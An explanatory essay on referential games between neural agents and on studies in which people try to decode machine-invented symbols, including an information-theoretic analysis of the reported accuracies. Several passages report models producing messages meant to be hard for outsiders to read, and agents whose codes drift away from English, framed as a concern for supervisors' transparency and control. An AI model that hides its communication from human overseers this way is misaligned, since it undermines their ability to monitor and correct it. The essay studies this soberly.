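# What human success at decoding machine-invented symbols shows about shared concepts

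## Referential games, human decoders and the question at issue

In a referential game, one agent sends a message about a target and another agent must pick the target from several candidates. Philosophers and game theorists have studied such games since the 1960s. In the 2010s, AI researchers began training deep neural networks to play them. These are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the two programs win regularly. Nobody supplies a language, and the programs develop their own code. The units of this code are called emergent symbols, meaning that their use arises from the agents' training rather than from any person's decision.

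Experimenters sometimes show these symbols to people and ask what they refer to. People often guess better than chance, but this does not by itself show that person and network share a concept, such as that of a dog. Analyses of the networks have also found symbols that depend on the brightness of a picture, or on which things tend to appear together in the image collection, and a person may guess these correctly too. How to interpret a good human score therefore depends on the design of the game, the pictures and the human test.

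### How the game works

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, ran one of the first versions with deep networks. A single round goes like this:

1. The computer draws two photographs at random, here a dog and a car, and marks the car as the target. The dog is the distractor, a candidate that is not the target.
2. The sender receives both photographs and the mark. It emits one symbol from a fixed vocabulary of 10 or 100, say symbol 7.
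3. The receiver gets both photographs and symbol 7, but no mark, and picks a photograph.
4. If the receiver picks the car, both agents earn a reward of 1. If it picks the dog, both earn 0.
5. The training procedure adjusts the weights of both agents so that choices that earned a reward become more likely, and the next round begins.

The computer shuffles the order of the photographs for each agent, because otherwise symbol 7 could come to mean "the one on the left". The two networks share no weights and learn only from the reward. Even so, in the basic version of the game, every pair of agents that Lazaridou and colleagues trained won at least 99% of its test rounds.

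Symbol 7 means nothing at the start of training. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) write in their survey of the field, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, that the symbols have "no ex-ante semantics". Symbol 7 could end up standing for cars in one training run and dogs in another, and both codes would receive the same reward. The reward doesn't even require 7 to stand for a kind of object. The sender could emit 7 whenever the target is the brighter of the two pictures and 3 whenever it is the darker, and the receiver could win by comparing their brightness. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that a similar strategy, comparing average pixel intensity in patches of the two images, might need as few as two symbols to handle photographs of about 500 kinds of things.

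The idea that arbitrary signals can acquire a use through coordination alone goes back to the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view in philosophy. Lewis was responding to an old puzzle, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007): if words get their meaning by agreement, in what language did people make the first agreement? His answer used games with a sender and a receiver. In the standard example, retold in Lepore and Stone's *David Lewis on Convention*, the sexton of a Boston church knows whether British troops are coming by land or by sea and hangs lanterns in the belfry. Paul Revere sees the lanterns and arranges the defence. One lantern for land and two for sea works, but the reverse works just as well, provided that both men follow the same code.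 The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that signals with no initial link to anything can become reliable in this way so long as sender and receiver have the same interests. The shared reward of a referential game guarantees that they do. Lepore and Stone also point out that meaning defined by successful coordination is very coarse, a weakness that the neural version inherits. A single lantern could mean that the British are coming by land, or it could be an order to prepare the land defences, and the payoffs are the same on either reading.

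### What the agents see

The photographs in the 2016 experiment came from ImageNet, a very large collection of pictures labelled by the kind of object they show. Lazaridou and colleagues used 100 photographs for each of 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, apple and car. A network called VGG, which other researchers had already trained to recognise objects, turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and the agents received only that list. In some runs the list held 1,000 numbers from VGG's final layer, which are in effect scores for the 1,000 kinds of object VGG was trained to recognise. In others it held 4,096 numbers from the layer just before.

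Using a pretrained vision network such as VGG spares the agents from learning to see from scratch, but it makes the results harder to interpret. VGG learned from labels that people had chosen, so human categories are present in the agents' input before they exchange any symbols. When the agents receive VGG's final-layer scores, their input is already close to a list of guesses at a human label. If symbol 7 then matches the category "dog" fairly well, this may be partly due to VGG rather than to anything the agents learned in the game. VGG may also have picked up accidental regularities in its training photographs, and those pass to the agents too.

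### A person in the receiver's place

To test whether people can read the code, an experimenter replaces the trained receiver with a person, who sees the sender's symbol and the candidate pictures and picks one of the pictures. A newcomer can't tell what "7" means without a clue, perhaps a few pictures for which the sender has used that symbol before. Lazaridou and colleagues instead gave the sender additional training in naming objects, which tied its symbols to English words, and showed participants the words.

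Decoding accuracy is the share of trials on which the person picks the target. The chance level is the accuracy of blind guessing, which is one divided by the number of candidates. It is 50% with two pictures and 10% with ten, the number that Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) use in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*. Lazaridou and colleagues report 68% accuracy for participants who chose between two pictures, which is 18 percentage points above chance. The same 68% with ten candidates would be a far stronger result, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the number of candidates.

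Experimenters have practical reasons to care about this question. Lazaridou and colleagues wanted codes that carry over to new situations and new partners, particularly humans, but *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) describes emergent codes as still largely opaque and hard to put into readable form. People who work with or supervise such agents need to know what their messages mean, which is why Carmeli and colleagues treat messages that outsiders cannot interpret as a concern for transparency and control. To be of much use to a supervisor, a correct reading of past messages also has to hold for messages the agents have yet to send, about pictures that nobody has tested.

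### Three claims about understanding

"People understand the symbols" can therefore mean at least three things. The first is that person and agent chose alike on the pictures in the experiment. The second is that they will choose alike on new pictures. The third is that they choose alike because the same properties of the pictures drive both choices.

Decoding accuracy measures only how often the person and the agent agree on the tested items. Strictly, it compares the person's choice with the target, but a well-trained receiver picks the target almost every time, so the difference is small. A shared concept is a rule for sorting things that the person and the agent both follow, on new cases as well as tested ones. It has to be inferred from accuracy, and that inference can be wrong even when accuracy is perfect.

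*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy experiment in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network correctly classified new pictures that kept to this arrangement. Such a network could be the sender in a referential game, with one symbol for the star pictures and another for the moon pictures. After seeing a few examples, a person would read the symbols as "star" and "moon" and get every trial right.

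The experimenter then moves the shapes. Geirhos and colleagues' network had learned position rather than shape, so its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer predicted shape. The person would still look for stars and moons. The person and the network agreed on every tested item, but on the new items the person using the symbols would do no better than chance.

Geirhos and colleagues identify at least three rules that solve their toy task: go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three rules give the same answers on the original arrangement, so more pictures of that kind would not have exposed the problem. Only pictures that break the arrangement can distinguish the rules. For instance, if the shapes vary in size, counting white pixels no longer works.

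### Shortcuts and their two forms

Geirhos and colleagues call the position rule a shortcut. They define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. Such a rule relies on an accidental regularity in the data and fails when that regularity is removed. A network that has only memorised its training pictures fails on new pictures from the same source, but a network that uses a shortcut succeeds on them. The usual practice of testing on pictures held back from the same collection therefore gives no protection against shortcuts.

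Shortcuts in referential games come in two forms, which affect a human test differently. One form relies on low-level features, such as average brightness. These are properties of pixel values or raw network activations that do not correspond to any kind of object. The brightness code described earlier is an example. There is good reason to suspect that real agents use something like it, because agents trained on photographs can win nearly as often when the pictures are random noise. People do not normally sort photographs by average brightness, so they will decode such a symbol only if brightness happens to go with something they do notice, for example if most of the bright pictures in the collection are snow scenes.

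The other form relies on category correlations, where one kind of thing tends to appear with another in a dataset. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows well in such pictures but fail when the cow stands on a beach, because the networks had learned to use grass as the predictor of "cow". Testing with human decoders does not rule out this shortcut, because people know the correlation too. Given a symbol they had learned to read as "cow" and a choice between a meadow and a street, most people would pick the meadow, and they would be right whether or not the sender's rule had anything to do with cows. Distinguishing the person from the agent requires a picture like the cow on the beach. Geirhos and colleagues note that context influences people as well, who react faster to an object in its expected place, but that missing context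 harms their judgements much less.

A hasty reading of high accuracy rests on what Geirhos and colleagues call the same strategy assumption, the tacit belief that human-like performance implies a human-like method. They caution against it with the example of rats that seemed to navigate a maze by fine differences in colour, even though rats have crude colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour.

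### Success without a common reading

Two artificial agents can coordinate perfectly and still use their signals differently. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) placed simulated agents in separate rooms. The sender saw one of two states, red or green, and sent a signal; the receiver then opened or closed a switch. Each state had one correct action. The agents could take either role and shared only the signal and the reward. After 10,000 rounds the pairs coordinated perfectly, but in about 40% of 1,000 runs the two agents used the signals in exactly opposite ways.

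Suppose red calls for opening the switch and green for closing it. Agent A sends signal x for red, and agent B correctly opens the switch. When B is the sender, B uses x for green, and A correctly closes the switch. So x means red when A sends it and green when B sends it. This mismatch causes no errors until a third agent joins, who would have to read x one way from A and the other way from B. With a newcomer added, the populations recovered only 80% of the maximum reward on average, and the runs with opposite readings accounted for the failures. When three agents trained together from the start and all of them interacted, their readings almost always converged.

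These learners were very simple, keeping a running score for each signal, and no person took part, so the 40% should not be used as an estimate for image games. Still, the result is one reason to use human decoding tests. A person is a new partner, and a code that a new partner can read is at least not private to two agents. But a new partner who reads the code correctly may still be following a different rule, as in the example of the stars and moons.

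The philosopher W. V. O. Quine took this worry further. In his thought experiment, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a translator meets a speaker of a wholly unknown language. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the translator writes down "rabbit". Later trials confirm this translation, since the speaker assents to "Gavagai?" when there is a rabbit and dissents when there is an owl. But those trials fit "undetached rabbit part" equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. He held that even everything the speaker is disposed to say and do fits several incompatible translations, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. A reader of decoding studies can leave that thesis undecided and still accept the weaker point that the trials actually run fit more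 than one rule. An experimenter can test between such rules by drawing a star in the wrong corner or finding a photograph of a cow on a beach, whereas Quine's translator cannot show the speaker a rabbit without its parts.

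## What the human decoding studies did and found

Three studies put people in the receiver's place, and each gave them a different kind of clue to the code. Lazaridou and colleagues tied the symbols to English words. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, drew each symbol as a point on a map and labelled its neighbours. Carmeli and colleagues supplied no key, but their symbols were invented words, many containing recognisable bits of English. The clue matters as much as the accuracy, because a participant may get the answer from the clue and learn little about the code.

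### English words as symbols

Lazaridou and colleagues (ICLR 2017) gave their sender 100 symbols and taught it to use each one as the name of a kind of object. During training, the sender switched at random between two tasks, spending half its time on each. In one task, it played the referential game for reward. In the other, it named the object in an ImageNet photograph, and the training procedure corrected its answers. Both tasks used the same early part of the network, so what the sender learned about pictures in one carried over to the other. The researchers hoped that a sender that had learned to answer "dolphin" to photographs of dolphins would also use that symbol in the game when the target was a dolphin.

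The naming lessons worked only in part. Lazaridou and colleagues looked at 632 pairs of ImageNet photographs in which the target was one of the 100 named objects. The sender used the object's name in 47% of them, compared with the 1% expected by chance. In the rest it used another word, although the right one was available. The two agents still reached full coordination in the game.

The lessons also brought the code as a whole closer to human categories. A sender trained with them used 88 of its 100 symbols, compared with 38 for a similar sender trained without them. The researchers grouped objects by the symbol the sender used most often for each one. They then measured purity, the share of objects that belonged to the most common category in their group, such as mammal or weapon. Purity rose from 41% to 70% with the lessons.

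For the human test, the researchers kept the naming lessons but switched the game to photographs from ReferItGame, a collection in which people had described marked regions of real scenes as part of a different game. Each pair was two such regions drawn at random. The sender had to refer to things like a stretch of sea or a patch of land using 100 object names it had learned from other photographs. The agents again reached perfect communication, and this time the sender used all 100 symbols.

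For each symbol, Lazaridou and colleagues then picked three pairs at random from those in which the sender had used that symbol and the trained receiver had chosen correctly. Two symbols had only two such pairs, which left 298 pairs. The accuracy therefore describes only messages that had already worked between the agents. These agents rarely failed, so the filter can't have removed many rounds, but it would matter a good deal in a study whose agents often failed.

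Participants on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower saw the two pictures and the English word, and picked the picture they thought was most related to the word. This task differs slightly from the receiver's, because a participant could simply judge which picture had more to do with dolphins, for example, without considering what a sender meant. Ten people rated each pair, and they picked the target in 68% of the 2,980 ratings, compared with 50% expected by chance. The link between target and choice was statistically significant (p < 0.0001) in a model that allowed for differences between participants and between words.

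The descriptions in ReferItGame give a rough estimate of how often the word could simply have named the thing in the picture. People's own descriptions contained any of the sender's 100 words in only 25 of the 298 pairs (8%), and not necessarily the word that the sender used. Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that in the large majority of cases the word could refer to the target only indirectly, if at all. That may be slightly overstated, because a description such as "the left side" does not name everything in the region. Still, the 25 pairs cannot explain the overall accuracy of 68%, because even if participants had got every one of them right, they would have needed about 65% on the other 273.

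Two of the pairs illustrate indirect reference. The sender produced "dolphin" for a picture of a stretch of sea, and 10 of 10 participants chose that picture. It produced "fence" for a patch of land, and 8 of 10 chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues call such links metonymic, meaning that a word for one thing stands for something associated with it, as "the crown" can stand for a monarch. These shifts are common in human languages, and participants evidently handled them well, but their success doesn't show whether the sender arrived at "dolphin" in a similar way.

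The authors call the result "far from perfect" but say that naming lessons on a separate set of pictures provide some grounding for communication with people. They find it encouraging that human flexibility can make up for a noisy vocabulary. The evidence supports these conclusions, but it doesn't show what the referential game contributed, because the study reports no comparison with an ordinary image classifier restricted to the same 100 names. Such a classifier might well label a stretch of sea "dolphin" too if it had to pick one of those names.

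### An unlabelled point among labelled ones

Tucker and colleagues wanted people to interpret a symbol that came with no English word attached. That would be hopeless with ordinary symbols, because symbol 7 is no closer to symbol 8 than to symbol 90, so knowing what 8 refers to doesn't help with 7. They therefore let the agents learn a position for each symbol in a continuous space, the way language models represent words of similar meaning by similar lists of numbers. The human study used a two-dimensional space, so each symbol was a pair of numbers that the experimenters could draw as a dot.

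The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Six classes are animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse) and four are vehicles (plane, car, ship and truck). The sender saw the target and sent one of ten symbols. The receiver then saw the target and a distractor from another class and chose between them.

Two features of the game encouraged the agents to put related symbols close together:

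- Random noise shifted each message on its way to the receiver, so the receiver sometimes mistook a symbol for one of its neighbours.
- The reward depended on the kind of mistake. A correct choice earned 1. Confusing two animals, or two vehicles, still earned 0.75, but confusing an animal with a vehicle earned nothing.

Under these rules, the agents do better if they surround the dot for "dog" with dots for other animals, because a slightly displaced message then reduces the reward only a little. The reward therefore included the division between animals and vehicles, so the agents did not have to discover it in the pictures.

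Human labels also influenced the training in other ways. The main text of the paper describes the agents as having "no explicit guidance on the tokens" (symbols). According to the appendix, however, agents have difficulty learning such a code from reward alone, so Tucker and colleagues added a second training signal that pushed the sender to use a separate symbol for each of the ten classes. This signal did not constrain where the ten dots lay. Instead of raw photographs, the agents received ten-number summaries from a network that had already learned to recognise the same ten classes with 95% accuracy. In effect, people's class labels determined how the sender divided up the pictures, and only the layout of the map emerged from the game.

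Participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw the map with eight blue dots, each labelled with its class, and one unlabelled red dot. Below the map were two pictures, one from each missing class, and participants chose the picture they thought the red dot most likely referred to. For example, if the missing classes were deer and truck and the red dot lay among "horse", "dog" and "cat", a sensible participant would pick the deer. The agents had trained on all ten classes, so the symbol was new only to the participant.

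The two missing classes were always one animal and one vehicle, a rule given in the appendix and mentioned only briefly in the main text. Participants therefore only had to decide whether the red dot belonged with the animals or the vehicles, and never had to distinguish, for example, a deer from a horse.

Tucker and colleagues trained five pairs of agents from scratch and collected about 300 answers on each. For comparison, they made a sixth map without any agents, by taking a language model's numerical representations of the ten class names and reducing them to two dimensions. The accuracies were as follows:

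| Map | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, run 1 | 294 | 49% |
| Agents, run 2 | 301 | 76% |
| Agents, run 3 | 296 | 70% |
| Agents, run 4 | 300 | 79% |
| Agents, run 5 | 305 | 74% |
| Language model | 597 | 66% |

The five agent maps average 70%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points across runs. Their lead over the language-model map is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.073).

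Run 1 accounts for much of the uncertainty. Its agents never learned to play well, and the dots for animals and vehicles did not separate, so participants had no basis for telling them apart. Excluding that run raises the average from 70% to 75%, and the lead over the language-model map then looks decisive (p < 0.0001). Tucker and colleagues report both versions and attribute the failure to a general difficulty of reinforcement learning, the reward-based training they used. The 70% is a better estimate of how well the whole procedure works, while the 75% is a better estimate of how well people do with agents that have learned the game.

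The very small p-value warrants some caution because the test treats the 1,799 answers as independent, although they concern only five maps, four from agents and one from the language model. Another language model, or another way of flattening its representations, might have produced a map that people found easier to read.

Tucker and colleagues believe this was the first demonstration of people understanding novel symbols, as opposed to familiar words in unfamiliar uses. Calling the symbols novel is fair, since no English word accompanied the red dot. They also describe the agents' symbols as interpretable and semantically meaningful. That holds for the layout of the maps at the level of animals and vehicles, but the human test did not cover finer distinctions.

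### Invented words for made-up flags

The senders in the work of Carmeli and colleagues were vision-language models, large networks trained on text and images together, and they already knew English. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote all the messages that the participants saw. The researchers explained the game to GPT-4o in a written prompt and told it what kind of message to produce, rather than training it to play. Its words are not emergent symbols in the strict sense, because no reward shaped their use. As with emergent symbols, though, no person decided what the words refer to.

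The pictures were synthetic flags. A language model made them by writing variations on the drawing code of real national flags, and 149 rendered properly. The researchers chose made-up flags so that descriptions had to rely on what was visible instead of a country's name. Each trial showed ten flags, and the sender had seen all ten when it wrote its message.

Participants read one of three kinds of message: five-word descriptions in ordinary English, single invented words, or five-word messages that GPT-4o had composed to be hard for outsiders to understand.

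For the single words, GPT-4o first invented a list of terms with definitions to suit the ten flags, then used a term to describe the target. Participants never saw the list, and how much they could guess without it must have varied a lot from word to word. An English speaker can more or less read terms such as "tristripe", "centrodot" and "redyelgrnbar", but "Rondak", which GPT-4o defined as a red background with a black-outlined circle, gives a newcomer very few clues to its meaning.

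The study had 15 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree and good to excellent English. Carmeli and colleagues prepared 50 trials for each kind of message and gave each participant 10 of each kind at random, so there were at most 150 answers per kind. Participants found the target 85% of the time from ordinary descriptions, 43% from single invented words and 31% from messages meant to be hard for outsiders.

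Even with plain English descriptions, people identified only 85% of the flags, partly because some descriptions were too vague. One of GPT-4o's five-word descriptions was "colorful geometric flag design", which would fit almost any of them. A score of 43% with invented words should therefore be compared with 85% rather than 100%. The dolphin-and-fence study has no such baseline because its participants never received a proper description of the same pictures.

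All three accuracies are well above the chance level of 10%, and the study shows that both artificial kinds of message are much harder to read than English. It doesn't settle which of the two is harder. Individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 10, 18 and 21 percentage points for the three kinds of message. With 15 people, the averages for the two artificial kinds are uncertain by about 5 points each, so the 12-point difference between them could be due to chance. The two kinds also differed in length, one word against five, and a longer message gives a reader more chances to find a clue.

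GPT-4o, put in the receiver's place without the sender's word list, did better than the participants on all three kinds of message, scoring 97%, 71% and 53%. Carmeli and colleagues conclude that models can develop ways of communicating that they understand better than people do. They suggest that GPT-4o may be better at the task in general, or may have an advantage in reading messages from a sender built like itself. The results for ordinary English suggest that the first reason plays some part, because GPT-4o was 12 points ahead even though those messages needed no decoding. Its lead was larger on the artificial messages, at 28 and 22 points, but its 97% on ordinary English is so close to the maximum that the leads are hard to compare. On the single invented words, the participants' 43% was within the range of the other three models tested, which scored 48%, 47% and 24%.

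### Related work from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments also have people and language models play referential games together, but they don't measure how well an untaught person decodes a machine's code. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) recruited 45 participants. Thirty played in pairs with each other, and the other 15 each played with a language model. All the participants first learned an artificial language that randomly paired 15 meanings with made-up words, such as "watopo" and "pikuku". They then used the language in the game, and finally labelled 27 meanings, 12 of them new.

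That design instead tests how a language changes when people or models use it. The participants' success in the game cannot be compared with the 68% or the 43%, because the experimenters had taught them the starting vocabulary. Unlike the decoding studies, the final block tests whether people have learned a rule or only memorised a list, by having them apply a code to meanings they had not practised.

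The codes of newer models may be harder to read than GPT-4o's flag words. *GlossoGen* (2026) describes agents built on models such as GPT 5.4 and Opus 4.7, which had to solve a task together under a time limit. Some of their messages drifted far from English, and not only through abbreviation. The paper argues, from examples rather than measured accuracy, that most people would struggle to decode such messages without significant time and context. This fits the flag study, where scores fell sharply once people could no longer use plain English as a guide.

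### How the studies compare

The accuracies are not directly comparable because the tasks and the number of candidates differ. In one task, participants chose which picture was more related to a word. In another, they chose which group a dot belonged with, and in a third, which flag an unfamiliar word described.

Tucker and colleagues tested five senders trained with the same procedure, and human accuracy ranged from 49% to 79%. The other two studies each used messages from a single sender, so they don't show how much accuracy varies between senders. Lazaridou and colleagues collected enough ratings to make 68% a precise figure for their one sender, but if results from their procedure vary by a similar amount from run to run, a second sender could have scored noticeably higher or lower.

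Finally, none of the three studies tested a code that developed from the game's reward alone. Before any participant saw a symbol, the sender already had object names in one study, class labels in another and a whole human language in the third. This is understandable, since people need some starting point for decoding, but it means that part of what participants recognised originally came from people.

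| | Lazaridou and colleagues | Tucker and colleagues | Carmeli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | One of 100 English object names | A point in a two-dimensional space | An invented word, or a five-word message; ordinary English for comparison |
| Sender's preparation | Reward from the game, plus lessons in naming 100 kinds of object | Reward from the game, plus a signal for a separate symbol per class | A written prompt; no training in the game |
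| What participants saw | A word and two regions of photographs | A map with eight labelled dots and one unlabelled dot, and two photographs | A message and ten synthetic flags |
| Candidates and chance level | 2; 50% | 2, always one animal and one vehicle; 50% | 10; 10% |
| Senders tested | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Answers | 2,980 | 1,496 on the agents' maps | At most 150 per kind of message |
| Human accuracy | 68% | 70% (49% to 79% across senders) | 43% for invented words; 31% for messages meant to be hard for outsiders |
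| Comparison | None with other messages | 66% with a language model's map | 85% with ordinary English |
| Authors' conclusion | Naming lessons give some grounding for communication with people | People can understand novel symbols from their position | Models can understand their own codes better than people do |

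## Working out what a given accuracy could come from

Participants in the three decoding studies picked the target 68% or 70% of the time from two candidates, and 31%, 43% or 85% of the time from ten. Each of these figures could have come from very different codes and readers. The amounts of information and ideal-reader accuracies below are calculated here from the published accuracies, and the studies do not report them.

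### What a result above chance establishes

Researchers usually start by testing an accuracy against the chance level. A significance test gives the probability that guessing would produce an accuracy at least as high as the one observed if symbols and targets were unrelated. If that probability is tiny, people's choices depend in some way on the target. In the dolphin-and-fence study by Lazaridou and colleagues, the estimated link between target and choice was 16.75 times its standard error. A ratio of about 2 is usually enough for statistical significance.

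That ratio shows how safely one can rule out pure guessing, but it is a poor guide to how well people read the code. With 2,980 independent answers, an accuracy of 52% would also have passed the usual threshold. The test also doesn't identify what the choices depend on, which could be the ordinary meaning of a word, the brightness of a picture or something that tends to appear with the target.

In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026), agents developed their own symbols for a cooperative task. A classifier (a program trained to predict categories) identified each agent's situation from the symbol 58% of the time, against a chance level of 25%. With a code that people had designed in advance, it was correct every time. The paper concludes that the emergent code was relevant to the task but did not match the features people had chosen. The code's relevance follows from the 58% accuracy,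 but the mismatch is less certain, because a code can follow the human features and still use the same symbol for different situations. If four situations are equally common, a code that uses one symbol for two of them limits the classifier to 75% accuracy, and a code that groups all four into two pairs, with one symbol per pair, limits it to 50%.

A test against chance also leaves open how many people can read the code. *Valid population inference for information-based imaging* (Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes, 2015) discusses this problem in neuroscience, where researchers train a program to tell from brain scans which of two conditions a person was in, then test whether the average accuracy across people exceeds 50%. Allefeld and colleagues argue that a person's true accuracy, free of measurement noise, cannot be below chance, because a scan cannot contain a negative amount of information.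 An average above chance therefore shows only that some people's scans carry information about the condition, not that this is typical.

Human decoding differs from this because people can misread a symbol consistently. Someone who swapped the meanings of two symbols, like the agents with opposite readings in the simulations of Kondylidis and colleagues, would score 0% even though every choice depended on the target. But an average above chance still requires only that some people, or some symbols, are above it. Allefeld and colleagues recommend estimating the share of the population that shows the effect. For a code, it would also be useful to estimate the share of symbols that people can read.

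### How much information an accuracy implies

Information theory lets us compare accuracies from tests with different numbers of candidates. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Identifying one picture out of ten takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. A participant who makes mistakes has shown less than that, and Fano's inequality gives the minimum information needed to reach their accuracy. According to *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012), Fano proposed the inequality in 1952 and formally published it in 1961.

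Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the reasoning behind it. Imagine that you know which picture a participant chose and want to know which one was the target. You first have to find out whether the choice was right. If it was wrong, you still have to find the target among the other pictures. Subtracting both uncertainties from the uncertainty at the start leaves the least information that the choice must have provided:

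information per trial ≥ log₂ M − H(e) − e × log₂(M − 1)

Here M is the number of equally likely candidates, and e is the error rate. H(e) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty about whether the choice was right. It equals −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e), which is 1 bit when right and wrong are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain.

For 68% accuracy with two candidates, e is 0.32 and H(e) is 0.904. The last term is zero because a wrong choice leaves only one other picture, and log₂ 1 is 0. The result is 1 − 0.904, or about 0.10 bits.

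| Accuracy | Candidates | Bits needed to identify the target | Least information shown | Share of what is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 2 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 31% | 10 | 3.32 | 0.24 | 7% |
| 43% | 10 | 3.32 | 0.53 | 16% |
| 85% | 10 | 3.32 | 2.24 | 67% |

So the lowest of the four accuracies, 31%, implies more than twice as much information as 68% does, because it comes from a harder choice. Although 43% is about half of 85%, it guarantees less than a quarter as much information.

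Anyone repeating the calculation should use the full formula. Textbooks often give a shorter version, (1 − e) log₂ M − 1, which is adequate when there are many candidates. Scarlett and Cevher point out that with two candidates it gives a meaningless negative number. For 31% accuracy with ten candidates, the shorter version gives 0.03 bits, while the full formula gives 0.24.

The formula applies to the participant's choice, but it also gives a minimum for how much information the symbol carried about the target. That information cannot increase between the symbol and the choice. So if the pictures alone give no hint of which one is the target, the symbol must have carried at least as much information about the target as the choice does.

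The symbol may have carried far more information. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017) lists a companion result for an ideal reader, who makes the best possible use of every symbol. This reader's error rate is at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits. An ideal reader who errs 32% of the time with two candidates therefore has at least 0.64 bits of uncertainty left, and the symbol supplied at most 0.36 bits. The true figure is about 0.10 bits if every symbol shifts the odds to 68 against 32, and 0.36 bits if the symbol identifies the right candidate in 36% of trials and gives no help in the rest.

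People are not ideal readers, so their accuracy doesn't set an upper limit on how much information a symbol carries. A symbol could identify the target completely, and a person could still score only 68% because they didn't know how to read it. Bits also measure only the amount of information, so the table doesn't distinguish a tenth of a bit about brightness from a tenth of a bit about dogs.

### How far a coarse code can go

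A coarse code only sorts items into a few broad groups. Someone who understood such a code perfectly could do only as well as a receiver's best strategy allows. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) derive that strategy in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*. The receiver rules out the candidates that do not fit the message and chooses among the rest with equal probability.

Take two candidates drawn at random, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of pictures in each group. The target falls in group k with probability p_k, and the distractor joins it there with probability p_k again. The chance that both pictures share a group is therefore the sum of the squared shares, Σp_k². When they share a group, the reader has to guess and is right half the time. Otherwise the reader is always right. The ideal accuracy is

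1 − ½ Σp_k²

If the pictures split evenly into two groups, the expected accuracy is 1 − ½(0.25 + 0.25), or 75%. If they split 76/24, it is 68%, the same as the human accuracy in the dolphin-and-fence study. So if 76% of the pictures were all natural or all man-made, someone could have matched the participants by learning from each English word only which of those two groups the target belonged to. With an even split, someone who made some mistakes could also score 68%, by getting 86% of pairs from different groups and 50% of pairs from the same group right.

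Participants may have taken only a broad distinction from the sender's words. Nobody has shown that they did, and the sender used 100 different words, so its vocabulary was not limited to two groups. But the overall accuracy can't rule this possibility out.

The formula depends only on the sizes of the groups, not on what they contain. Sorting photographs into animals and objects gives the same ideal accuracy as sorting them into bright and dark, if both sortings split the photographs in the same proportions. Even random groups would give that accuracy, as long as the reader had a list of which picture belonged to which group. Ben Zion and colleagues prove a similar result for the agents' training. In the standard game with independently drawn candidates, the best achievable score depends only on how often the sender uses each message, and a random assignment of messages can be optimal. The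 proof doesn't account for the limits of real networks, so it shows what is possible in the game rather than what trained agents usually do.

With ten candidates, the calculation reduces to counting groups. Suppose the ten pictures fall into three groups. If the target is one of four pictures in its group, the reader finds it a quarter of the time. Averaged over all ten possible targets, each group that is present adds one correct answer in ten, whatever its size. So three groups give an accuracy of 30%. Sometimes a group is missing from the ten, which lowers the average slightly. For M candidates drawn at random and K equally large groups, the ideal accuracy is

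(K/M) × (1 − (1 − 1/K)^M)

| Equal groups in the code | Ideal accuracy, two random candidates | Ideal accuracy, ten random candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 20% |
| 3 | 83% | 29% |
| 5 | 90% | 45% |
| 10 | 95% | 65% |
| 27 | 98% | 85% |

On this scale, the flag study's 31% is about what a three-group code allows, and its 43% is about what a five-group code allows. Reaching 85% takes about 27 groups. GPT-4o's code had more than three or five groups. Carmeli and colleagues report that its word lists for the single-word messages had 10.6 entries on average, roughly one for each of the ten pictures. But someone without the list may get only "something with stripes" from an unfamiliar word, and so distinguish fewer groups than the code does.

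The table also shows why two-candidate tests are weak evidence of fine distinctions. If the two candidates are chosen at random, a code that names only ten broad categories would allow 95% accuracy, and researchers would have trouble distinguishing it from a code that names hundreds of things.

Coarse codes also show how far Fano's minimum can fall below the information a symbol actually carries. For 29% accuracy with ten pictures, the minimum is 0.21 bits. A three-group symbol that produces this accuracy carries 1.43 bits on average, because it reliably rules out most of the pictures. Accuracy doesn't reflect this because a wrong picture from the right group counts the same as any other wrong picture.

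#### The choice of distractors

The same code can produce very different accuracies depending on which pictures the experimenter pairs. Suppose a code has one symbol for each of two groups of pictures. An ideal reader gets 100% if the target and distractor always come from different groups, and 50% if they always come from the same one. If a share c of the pairs come from different groups, the accuracy is ½ + c/2. In their map study, Tucker and colleagues always paired an animal with a vehicle, so even a code with just one symbol for animals and one for vehicles would have allowed a perfect score.

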